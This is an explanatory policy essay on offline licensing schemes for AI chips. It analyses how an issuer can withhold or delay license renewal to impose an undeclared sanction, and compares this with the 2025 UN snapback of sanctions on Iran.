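# Withholding license renewal as an undeclared sanction in AI chip licensing regimes

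## Expiring licenses for AI chips and why they are called automatic

An AI chip is a processor specialized for training or running AI models, and companies usually install such chips by the thousand in data centers. Since early 2024 a small group of researchers has proposed building them so that they stop working unless somebody outside the data center keeps supplying permission. The permission is a license: a short digital message, signed with a secret cryptographic key, that lets one chip do a set amount of work or run for a set time. When it runs out, the chip halts until the next license arrives. The design goes by the name of offline licensing, because the owner can load the license as a file and the chip needs no live internet connection. (An export license is something else, a government's permission to ship goods abroad. Confusingly, the two turn up in the same papers.)

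The issuer is whoever decides whether to sign the license. It could be a government, a body created by treaty, or a company.

Researchers settled on chips because the other ingredients of an AI system, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and so hard to control. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that a chip is a physical object that one party can withhold from another, and that very few firms can make a good one. TSMC dominates fabrication, Nvidia dominates design, and ASML is one of a handful of companies that build the manufacturing equipment. As of 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced were high-end data-center AI chips, so a rule about them would not affect phones or cars. Frontier developers may use more than 100,000 of these chips to train a system, and states could count them if they ever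 agreed to limit AI training.

Suppose a company runs 20,000 AI chips in one country under licenses issued by an agency of another. Each license covers 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal timer), the figure in the sample license in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). At an assumed speed of 1.5 billion cycles a second, a license lasts a little under eight days. Every week the operator sends the agency a list of device numbers, and the agency sends back 20,000 small license files. If the agency doesn't send the files one week, the chips use up their remaining cycles and are all idle some days later, without anyone from the agency entering the country, cutting a cable or sending a shutdown command.

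At that point, the operator knows only that no license came. The data center is equally idle whether the agency caught the company cheating, has a backlog, or is withholding the license because a minister wants something unrelated to chips from the operator's government.

### From catching smugglers to pausing AI

The early proposals were mostly about smuggling. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but chips were still getting there, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for ideas for hardware features that might earn a chip an exemption from the controls. In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license". A security module would make the chip's functioning depend on a key that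 the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, much as some paid software does. The intended targets were owners who acquired chips in breach of export rules and users who refused a legally required check. The report also mentions enforcing international agreements, but as a later application.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed licensing in a report for the research institute RAND the same year. They divided it into a license, a meter that counts some measure of use, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the count runs out. Petrie credits both teams with the idea and gives the same reason for its appeal, that it would make a stolen or smuggled chip useless.

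His own proposal was a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver through firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip. As an incentive for the industry, he suggested that governments might let a seller supply customers whom export rules otherwise exclude if its chips would stop working for unauthorized users. He also proposed that, if dangerous AI capabilities were discovered, regulators could withdraw the use of chips "simply by not re-issuing new licenses".

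That second purpose expanded over the next year and a half. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) said a license could stop chips used in violation of international agreements as well as smuggled chips. O'Gara and colleagues, writing up an August 2024 workshop, still wanted licenses for exports to places with a high risk of theft or resale. They also argued that if countries can enforce safety rules on chips, each has more reason to believe the others are complying, and so more reason to cooperate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, discussed a related device, the flexHEG, a proposed tamper-protected processor that checks or enforces agreed rules on an AI chip. They went further, arguing that its most distinctive advantages were in international governance.

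By September 2025, offline licensing was part of a plan to halt frontier training worldwide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of rules and devices that would block training runs above a threshold of total computation. It gives 10<sup>25</sup> operations as an example of the initial ceilings cited in regulatory proposals. The plan also includes chip registries, production quotas and export controls. Its stated aim is to make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal. One co-author is from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier training.

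The mechanism hardly changed in those twenty months, but who would be subject to it changed a great deal. Under export controls, a government grants or refuses foreign firms something it never promised them, and few people expect it to be neutral. A state that joins an agreement to pause AI has given something up in return for the other parties' promises, and will presumably want to know on what grounds its data centers can be shut down. An issuer that plainly takes sides is tolerable for catching smugglers, but it is much less obvious that one would be tolerable under a treaty.

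### What exists at the end of 2026

No government is publicly known to run a licensing regime of this kind for AI chips. The nearest example O'Gara and colleagues cite is a commercial one, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licenses to unlock particular functions of chips they already have. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version for AI chips could be released within twelve months in the best case, and the January CNAS report estimated 18 months to four years for hardware secure enough to resist tampering. Petrie's best-case date has passed, but the delay is little evidence about whether the engineering is feasible, since no government ordered anyone to do it.

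Location checking, which people often confuse with licensing, has progressed. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply that establishes its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The regulator learns roughly where the chip is, or can at least rule out some locations, but the chip keeps computing whatever the result.

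Even a location check based on response times requires some judgment, because a slow reply can come from a congested network or from a chip that someone has moved. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such a check for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. As of early December 2026, it is close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century. Her sources said the text had changed little in the negotiations, so the version a House committee passed in March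 2026 is probably a fair guide to it. Under the central duty, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department must within a year of enactment require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or periodic audits of the building where the chips are supposed to be. According to a Reuters summary in The Standard, chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

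On 30 November 2026, a few days before Scott acted, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States (newer companies whose business is renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 and says it covers over 100,000 data-center processors. The software runs on the customer's servers and reports to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* states that it cannot turn chips off remotely. It is unclear what happens to a provider that declines to install the software, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties.

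Nvidia now accepts tracking, at least for some customers, after its industry resisted it for over a year, but it has not extended that acceptance to licensing. When the idea of disabling exported chips came up in August 2025, the company said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It objected partly because hackers could exploit them and partly, in Transformer's reading, because foreign customers would stop trusting the chips.

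Location tracking and expiring licenses could still be combined. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that restrict their own operation in a forbidden area, and regulators who deactivate chips after locating them there. An issuer could also require a chip to pass a location check before renewing its license. The central duty of the March text doesn't require this, but a country that installs the tracking will have built part of what a licensing regime needs.

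### The appeal of a default

Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that could "remotely or automatically" shut down large clusters of chips. The word "automatically" is appealing for an expiring license because the chips stop unless somebody renews it. Ordinary ways of punishing a state require somebody to act. A council has to vote on a resolution, which one member may block. Inspectors have to ask to enter a site, the host may refuse or stall, and everyone then argues about what the inspectors saw. With an expiring license, the issuer never has to reach the chips, so it makes no difference whether they are under armed guard.

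Aarne, Fist and Withers hoped that mechanisms on the chip would let policymakers think beyond slow, complex structures like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The later CNAS paper called control through licenses "consistent and predictable" for the user. Petrie expected owners to prefer occasional paperwork to a regulator with remote access to their machines.

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare chip licensing to payroll tax, which employers withhold from wages so that the government doesn't have to collect it later. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't hold when a license is refused by mistake. A worker who has paid too much tax can claim a refund, but a data center left idle for a month can't recover that time, even if it gets new licenses, and in a race between AI developers the lost month may be what mattered.

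The objection to calling the arrangement automatic is that somebody did refuse to renew the license. The political judgment that used to be made in the council chamber is now made at renewal, where fewer people are watching. A compliance finding is a formal decision, under the procedure an agreement lays down, that a party has or has not met its obligations. A sanction here means a burden that someone imposes on a state or its firms to punish them or change their conduct, whether or not anyone announces it as a sanction. The agency in the earlier example can impose a sanction by not answering a renewal request, unless it may stop signing only after a compliance finding. In that case, it is carrying out a decision that others made openly.

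Petrie's paper describes two situations in which a regulator might withhold licenses. In the first, an inspector finds chips missing and the regulator stops licensing those particular chips, which is close to a finding that their owner broke a rule. In the second, somebody detects very dangerous capabilities in a frontier AI system, and regulators respond by delaying licenses "more broadly". Many of the owners affected by that delay would have broken no rule. The delay might be sensible in an emergency, but a person would have to decide that there was an emergency, how broadly to delay licenses, and for how long.

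He leaves open who that person works for, but thinks the issuer should probably not be a chip manufacturer, because a company might sign too readily to avoid the bad publicity of denying licenses. If a rival government were the issuer, the other side would worry that it would refuse too readily. O'Gara and colleagues list how licenses should be issued as an open question, and call it "primarily a policy question, not a technical question".

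## What the chip decides and what the issuer decides

Most steps in an offline licensing scheme are arithmetic. In the firmware design that Petrie published in 2024, only one of the six steps in a license cycle, the issuer's decision, requires judgment.

1. Request (computed). The operator collects each chip's device ID, a unique number that should be very hard to change, and sends the list to the regulator, by email if need be. The regulator may also want to know who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
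2. Decision (judged). The regulator works out whether this owner is entitled to use these chips.
3. Signature (computed). A computer holding the regulator's secret signing key, or private key, signs one small file per chip. The file contains the device ID, a license ID and an allowance of clock cycles.
4. Check (computed). The chip runs four tests. The device ID has to match its own. The license ID has to be higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can load the same license twice. The allowance has to be reasonable, which a negative number isn't. And the signature has to fit the regulator's public key, a number in the chip's firmware that can check signatures but not make them.
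5. Countdown (computed). The chip records the license ID, adds the allowance to its meter and subtracts from the meter as the clock ticks.
6. Halt (computed). At zero the chip stops and looks in its memory for another license. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no more work until one arrives.

An operator can of course lie in the request, and catching the lie is part of the regulator's decision.

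Petrie's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles lasted a little under eight days at the speed assumed earlier. At an illustrative 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, it lasts

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

The license sets a number of cycles and has no expiry date, so two data centers that load identical licenses at the same time can stop on different days if their chips run at different speeds. Petrie chose cycles because they are the closest stand-in for running time and every AI chip can already count them. Any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power, so an operator who has to reboot two days into a 6.8-day allowance loses the other 4.8 days.

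Some versions of chip licensing slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the RAND variant, in which an unlicensed processor drops to 1% of its performance. For a company training a frontier model, that is much the same as a halt.

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes moving the cycle from the firmware to the circuits. He would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling an operation the chip can't do without, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors and that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. Ansari thinks the transistor budget looks tight once designers add protection against physical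 attacks, and classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype.

In this design, each block generates a fresh random number and sends it to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number. The block checks the license and raises its allowance, which starts at zero every time the chip powers on.

These changes make cheating harder and make the owner more dependent on the issuer. Under the 2024 design, an operator could keep several licenses in the chip's memory. Petrie wanted this to avoid needless interruptions, but he also listed license "stockpiling" as an attack because it would let chips keep running after regulators stopped approving them. Under the 2025 design, a license can't be stored for later use, because it would have to answer a random number that the block hasn't generated yet.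 After a power cut, the chip immediately needs a new license from the issuer, even if it received one an hour before.

The 2025 design also makes the issuer harder to replace. In the 2024 version, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could presumably replace the issuer through an update. In the 2025 version, the factory builds the key into the circuit, so a state that buys the chips and later falls out with the issuer can't appoint another unless the factory also built in a second key.

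Neither design covers the licensing decision. The 2024 paper leaves its regulators "unspecified". A footnote in the 2025 paper reads "How authorization decisions are made is out of scope for this paper", and lists domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement as possible decision-makers. This is a reasonable way to divide an engineering problem, but it means that nothing in the hardware restricts an issuer's reasons for refusing a license.

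### One error message for every cause

If a data center's chips stop running, the operator can't tell whether the issuer has refused to renew the license or has a backlog. Somebody may also have cut the connection over which licenses arrive, or destroyed the issuer's signing keys, in which case the chips will never run again. Petrie lists both among the threats to his 2025 design, and proposes keeping backup keys in several places, making licenses last for days, and delivering licenses by satellite or on a physical storage device. He adds that a flaw in the security blocks could also stop legitimate use.

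The chip ends up in the same state if the fault is on the issuer's side or in the connection. It can detect only whether it has a valid license, and neither design includes a message that means "refused".

The chip has a deadman's switch, a mechanism that stops it unless it keeps receiving approval. Petrie considers this necessary because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in an unknown place. As a result, not renewing a license has the same effect as ordering the chip to stop, but leaves less evidence.

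Withholding is also hard to prove. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses this problem for firmware updates. Anyone can prove that a party signed an update by showing the signature, but proving that a party did not sign would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key. The same reasoning applies to licenses. The license file in the 2024 design has no date, so a license that the issuer signed on Friday, after the chips stopped, looks the same as one that it signed on Monday and that got lost on the way. The parties would have to settle the dispute from emails and server logs, which each side keeps for itself.

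### Automatic consequences and automatic determinations

When people call licensing automatic, they usually mean that the chip halts once its allowance reaches zero, regardless of anyone's objections. Deciding whether a breach occurred would be automatic only if a fixed rule settled it from facts that nobody has to interpret. Most of Petrie's designs automate the halt but not that decision.

The issuer decides most questions, but a chip can settle a few alone. The 2024 paper suggests taking several readings of the same usage to detect tampering with the meter. If the readings disagree, the chip discards the rest of its license. This penalizes suspected tampering without involving a regulator, and presumably a faulty sensor could trigger the same penalty. A cap on total operations works similarly, with the chip counting its operations and stopping at the limit.

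Even a cap requires some judgment. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that a developer could split a large training run into many small ones, each below the limit. Someone would have to look across many machines and decide whether the small runs were really one large one, even though each chip's report that it had stayed within its allowance would be true.

The most complete attempt to automate the renewal itself comes from outside arms control. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a way for the people affected by a deployed AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with some independence) to decide whether it may keep running. They separate a slow loop, which decides once per period and signs a license, from a fast loop on the chip, which meters use and halts. In the slow loop a formula replaces the official. Supporters and objectors put in contributions, and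 each side's score is

(√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … )<sup>2</sup>,

where the c's are the individual contributions. Square roots favor breadth over wealth. In their example five supporters contribute 4 each and score (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100. One objector contributes 36 and scores 36. The agent gets its license if the difference, here 64, clears a threshold that the designers set in advance, although the objector put in more than all the supporters together. An agent that is already running needs no larger a margin than a new one, and may need a smaller one, so the formula can lean towards renewal.

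So a renewal can be decided by a fixed rule, at least when the question is a matter of counting. But the formula only operates within a safety limit that somebody else certifies, and no amount of support can override that certificate. The formula also can't establish harm, because hardware can record which model ran and how much computing it used, but not whether the result hurt anyone. Chandra and colleagues therefore leave that finding to people outside the chip and allow it to be challenged. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm altogether, although a treaty on frontier AI would mainly be about such harm. They still regard whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority.

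### Three ways to decide a renewal

The issuer could sign unless a fact on a list is present, and a computer could check for those facts. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that approvals could be automatic under normal conditions. The issuer would refuse if the chip had been moved to a prohibited jurisdiction, had links to a disallowed actor, or fell under new export controls.

The entries differ in kind, though. A chip's location is a matter of fact, which a location check can help establish. Who counts as a disallowed actor depends on a register of names that somebody keeps. New export controls are a change in government policy, and an operator can lose its licenses because of them even if it has kept every promise it made. If the issuer can add to the list of grounds for refusal whenever it likes, the list hardly restrains it, because it only has to announce a ground before using it.

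Case-by-case review requires more of the issuer. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes periodic check-ins at which hardware must attest its compliance and a licensing or oversight authority verifies the attestation. Petrie and Aarne mention making licenses conditional on auditors receiving evidence that the chips' use met agreed guarantees. Review suits questions that no list could anticipate, such as whether a developer tested a model properly before training a larger one. But short licenses leave little time for review. One that lasts 6.8 days comes up for renewal about 54 times a year. If a reviewer needs two weeks to settle a hard question and the operator has nothing in reserve, the data center will sit idle for about a week even if the answer is yes.

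Under free choice, the issuer signs or doesn't sign as it sees fit. Al Ramiah and colleagues come close to this when they say that renewals could depend on "current risk levels", and so does Petrie's 2024 paper, which suggests that regulators might delay licenses broadly in an emergency. The 2025 paper describes a scenario that makes a serious argument for free choice, in which a frontier laboratory finds that a common way of developing AI leads to power-seeking systems capable of making bioweapons. No one would want to wait for a review of each data center in that case, and the discovery is unlikely to have been listed beforehand. But an operator that has broken no rule can't distinguish an honest emergency from a pretext, because the issuer owes it no explanation in either case.

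A list is the closest of these to an automatic determination, provided that the issuer can't extend it alone and that somebody else establishes the facts. But even if the agreement requires the issuer to sign unless it finds a listed fact, the chip still halts without a signature. The meter keeps running down while the parties argue about whether the fact is present, so the chip halts before the treaty's requirement to sign takes effect.

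### Whose signature it is

The same refusal means different things depending on who makes it.

The issuer could be the state where the chips are. Aarne and Petrie consider having each device licensed by the government of the jurisdiction where it is supposed to operate. They class this as discretionary enforcement, because the authority could arbitrarily restrict particular users' chips, and they warn that governments might abuse it. The danger is mainly to domestic companies and citizens, since no foreign government can stop the chips. That also means the license does little to hold the host state to a treaty, because a government that has decided to break the treaty will sign its own licenses.

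Host-state licensing could still help with what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". A government might claim to have lost some chips and then use them in a secret data center. If it could prove to other governments that it was denying licenses to the missing chips, a genuine loss would be less alarming.

An exporting state is in a much stronger position. It could withhold the license when somebody diverts chips to an unauthorized jurisdiction, a use that Ansari describes. That refusal responds to something that happened to the chips, but the same key also controls chips that were never diverted. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political rather than technical, since it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will reject. A buyer may still accept the arrangement if the alternative is no chips at all, as in Petrie's idea of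 relaxing export controls for chips that need licenses. Accepting it as a condition of sale does not mean the buyer agrees that the seller should judge its compliance with a treaty.

A treaty body at least has a mandate from the states whose chips it licenses. Those states can specify in advance which facts matter, who establishes them and when the body has to sign, so a refusal could follow from a compliance finding under a procedure they had all accepted. This is not guaranteed, because the body's members are governments, and depending on how many of them have to sign, one member may be able to block a renewal, just as an exporting state could on its own. Ansari notes that people have proposed spreading the authority across several jurisdictions, but that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

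### Putting the rules on the chip

States that can agree on rules might not need an issuer, because they could write the rules into the chip and have it enforce them without a license. Aarne and Petrie call this a ruleset-based agreement when all or most flexHEG devices work this way. For example, a device might block training above a certain amount of computation unless the model had passed certain safety checks. They write that states could, in theory, release such devices with little or no further oversight.

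For this to work, the chip has to detect a forbidden computation from technical information alone. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this is entirely feasible, because malicious use often lies in what somebody does with the results, and the chip has no information about that. They suggest combining outright bans on some kinds of training with an expectation that developers share safety results for other powerful models. People would have to read those safety results and decide how to respond.

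The rules also have to change as AI techniques develop and engineers find bugs in the first versions, but an owner who dislikes a new rule could choose not to install it. Aarne and Petrie therefore give the firmware itself a limited life, for example three months, or perhaps one month for the earliest versions. If the device's clock reaches that limit before the owner installs a new version, the device locks down or falls back to a more restrictive set of rules. In their basic scheme, a new version needs the signatures of all the approvers, who would probably be major states or blocs.

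The reply doesn't remove the issuer, because the chips stop unless somebody signs something every three months. Aarne and Petrie recognize the danger that failed negotiations over the next version would lock every device, and they propose letting a smaller share of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current one. But an extension also needs signatures, which states can withhold.

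The change is still an improvement on weekly licenses. There are about four decisions a year instead of 54, and each concerns a set of rules for everyone instead of a particular company's chips. An approver that blocks both a new version and an extension stops its own data centers along with its rival's, so it has less reason to do it out of spite. Aarne and Petrie worry, however, that an approver that has secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable only other people's.

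Petrie and Aarne describe another way to enforce updates, in which the issuer again has an open role. Chips would need periodic licenses, and each license would specify the oldest firmware version it works on. If an owner skipped an update, the next license wouldn't work. If licenses last three months, owners can ignore a new rule for up to three months, which gives regulators a reason to prefer shorter licenses.

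States could also use flexHEGs only for verification, without enforcement on the chip. The device would produce evidence of what it had computed and under which version of the rules, and owners could update whenever they chose. If a state broke the agreement or stopped providing evidence, the others would retaliate by other means, probably including leaving the agreement. This would leave no renewal to withhold, but also no automatic halt. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced on the chip, because no state's chips could be locked while a cheating rival's ran unrestricted.

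Designers could keep the halt without depending on an issuer only if they gave up forced updates. Owners would then install a new version only if it let them do more, so in practice the rules could only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie call this arrangement a ratchet. No state could stop anyone's chips by failing to sign, and no later version could require owners to report to an outside authority. But nobody could tighten the rules in response to a new danger, or make owners fix a security flaw in the original firmware, even if the flaw let through what the firmware was meant to block. Petrie and Aarne raise the same objection to any fallback version that nobody can revoke.

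A ratchet therefore has to start out strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine states adopting one after a major incident, banning all workloads above a moderate threshold of computation and then adding exceptions as they learn which are safe. But developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation, so workloads below the threshold might be harmless in the first year and dangerous some years later, when no one could lower the threshold on chips already in use.

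## How nonrenewal can punish without a declared sanction

A government can stop a data center by revoking a license that has no end date, or by granting only temporary licenses and letting one expire. The chips end up idle either way, but revocation requires the government to do and explain more beforehand.

Suppose a treaty body has five member states and must decide unanimously, and one of them, state A, wants to stop a data center in another country. If the data center has a permanent permission, A must propose revoking it and persuade the other four, and the chips keep running unless all five agree. The other four will want to know what the operator did wrong, and the minutes will probably show who proposed the revocation, on what grounds, and how each state voted.

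If the data center instead needs a license that the five renew every week, the chips stop when the five can't agree. A can therefore stop them by withholding its consent, without proposing anything. Unless the rules require reasons, A doesn't have to give any, and the minutes may show only that the members postponed the item.

Nonrenewal means any failure to issue the next license before the current one expires, whether through refusal, delay or silence, so officials can cause it by doing nothing. Majority voting would reduce any single member's power, since it takes three of the five members to revoke a license and three to keep a renewal from getting a majority. But a member who abstains or misses the meeting helps the operator in a vote on revocation and hurts it in a vote on renewal.

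### What the operator experiences

An open refusal is the easiest form of nonrenewal for the company with 20,000 chips, whose licenses last about 7.7 days each. The agency writes that it will not renew, perhaps with a reason, and the company can use the days left on its licenses to save its work, warn its customers and, if it can, appeal.

If the agency doesn't answer a renewal application, the operator doesn't know whether to shut down its training run in an orderly way or wait another day. The operator has no decision to appeal, and it may hesitate to complain because the agency might only be behind on its work and take offense.

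An agency can do a lot of damage by issuing licenses late, and still truthfully report that it approved every request. If each batch of licenses lasts 7.7 days and arrives three days after the previous one ran out, the chips sit idle for three days out of every 10.7, and the company loses 28% of its computing.

The agency could also approve every request on time but grant shorter licenses. Suppose it cuts each license to a tenth of its length, or about 18.5 hours. If the next license always arrives promptly, the company loses no computing, but it needs approval ten times as often and can hardly promise a customer two uninterrupted weeks. A one-day backlog, which the company might previously have survived on the time left on its licenses, now stops all its computing.

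Petrie's licenses count cycles, not days, so a smaller allowance looks the same in the license file. The difference is how often the agency signs. If it halves the allowance but still signs once a week, the chips run for a little under four days and then sit idle until the next batch, so the company gets just over half of the computing it paid for.

New conditions for renewal are harder to object to. The agency might ask for customers' names, an inspection or safety test results, and each request may be reasonable. The operator will see these requests as more paperwork, unless a contract forbids it to name a customer or the inspectors have no free date before the licenses expire. A condition can also single out a country without naming it. Aarne and Petrie worry that states with a controlling share of votes over flexHEG rules could throttle a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state.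 They might do so over a political disagreement, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology.

Each license file contains a device ID, so the agency can refuse renewal to one owner, one country, or 2,000 chips in a hall of 20,000 without having to disguise its choice in a general rule. A training run that uses the whole hall may have to stop and restart on fewer chips, so losing a tenth of them can reduce the work done by more than a tenth. A competitor with the same chips is unaffected. Aarne and Petrie contrast this with a region lock, under which a device works only if it can verify that it is close enough to an approved server. Whoever owns the servers has some control over where chips can run, but can't discriminate between devices.

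A government that wants to apply pressure without starting an open dispute will probably delay a renewal or add conditions rather than refuse it in writing, as governments have sometimes done with ordinary permits.

### The Iran snapback

A default is what happens if nobody reaches a decision. When the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions on Iran, it deliberately reversed the default so that, if a party to the nuclear deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used this provision in 2025.

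In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The Council's earlier sanctions would end once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed Iran's first steps.

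The difficulty was what to do if Iran later broke the deal. A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Restoring the sanctions in the ordinary way would have required Russia and China to let a new resolution pass. The Council avoided this by agreeing in advance to vote on the opposite question:

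1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of something it believes to be "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt that resolution, the old sanctions apply again from midnight after the thirtieth day, unless it decides otherwise.

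This procedure became known as snapback. A veto ordinarily protects a country from new sanctions. But under snapback, France could veto a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted, and the sanctions would return even if the other fourteen members supported the resolution. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this, because keeping the sanctions lifted required the Council to adopt a resolution.

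The same resolution set the opposite default for nuclear-related supplies to Iran. A joint commission's recommendation to approve a supply took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Diplomats could choose a default for each kind of decision because they were writing rules for people. The chips in Petrie's designs need a valid signature to run, so a missing signature can't count as approval.

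The United Kingdom, France and Germany (the E3) began the 30-day process on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). On 19 September, South Korea, which held the presidency, put the required draft resolution to continue sanctions relief to a vote. Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, reports that the draft received four of the nine votes it needed, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine members voted against, including three with a veto, but the draft would have failed even without the vetoes because it had too few votes in favor. Guyana and South Korea abstained. South Korea's representative said he abstained to encourage diplomacy, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, but his abstention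 helped Iran no more than a vote against would have.

The British representative said at that meeting that her country had offered Iran a way to extend the resolution, which required Iran to resume cooperation with the IAEA, address concerns about its uranium stockpile and return seriously to negotiations. On 26 September the Council voted on a six-month extension proposed by Russia and China, and members disagreed about whether Iran had done enough. Russia pointed to an agreement that Iran had signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. France replied that Iran had not resumed cooperation or made clear where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were. The extension failed by the same 4 votes to 9, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) reports. The E3 could have ended the process by telling the Council that the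 issue was resolved, so the states that made the complaint also judged whether Iran had answered it. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

Iran, Russia and China deny that Britain, France and Germany (the E3) validly triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Iran's foreign minister called the procedure "legally void, politically reckless and procedurally flawed", and blamed the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and the E3's failure to keep their own commitments. Russia called the E3 "chronic violators". Britain answered that a participant only has to notify the Security Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. On the wording alone, Britain's argument seems stronger. Resolution 2231 encourages states to use the deal's own dispute procedures, but the paragraph on notifications doesn't make that a condition, or require anyone to establish that the belief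 is true. Iran, Russia and China need a further principle, such as that a state which broke the deal has lost the right to invoke its penalties.

The resolution also had an expiry date, 18 October 2025, after which the Council was to drop the Iranian nuclear issue unless the old sanctions had already returned. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains that Russia and China consider the resolution to have expired in full, leaving nothing to enforce, while the E3 and most Council members consider the sanctions restored.

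Russia and China have since used an expiry date against the other side. The restored sanctions provided for a panel of experts to monitor them, but in April 2026 the two states apparently rejected the candidates. In September, they vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year, which eleven of the fifteen members had supported, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The UK Foreign Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* concedes that the panel will no longer operate but maintains that the sanctions still bind every state.

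The snapback of sanctions on Iran was harsh, but it began with a formal notification. Although this was an allegation rather than a compliance finding, Iran knew who was accusing it and of what, and had 30 days to respond. A company whose chip licenses don't arrive may not know who is accusing it, of what, or how long it has to respond.

States also have less room to act on legal disagreements when chips enforce the licenses. UN sanctions depend on states to carry them out, and a state that considers them void can ignore them. The United States says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). A chip without a license stops working regardless of which side is right about the law. Resolution 2231 also protected contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions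 returned, if they were consistent with the nuclear deal, but a data center with no licenses can't serve its existing customers.

### A test for an undeclared sanction

Issuers will sometimes refuse licenses for good reasons, so a refusal alone doesn't amount to a sanction. Four questions help to tell the difference:

- Did the issuer treat similar owners or countries differently?
- Was its reason outside the criteria for granting a license?
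- Did anyone attach a demand about something other than the license?
- Was there no compliance finding?

The wording of the third question matters because a regulator that asks an owner to produce its missing chips is also making a demand. Most of the E3's demands of Iran concerned the nuclear deal. France's insistence that Iran resume negotiations with the United States was less clearly related to the deal, since the United States had left it.

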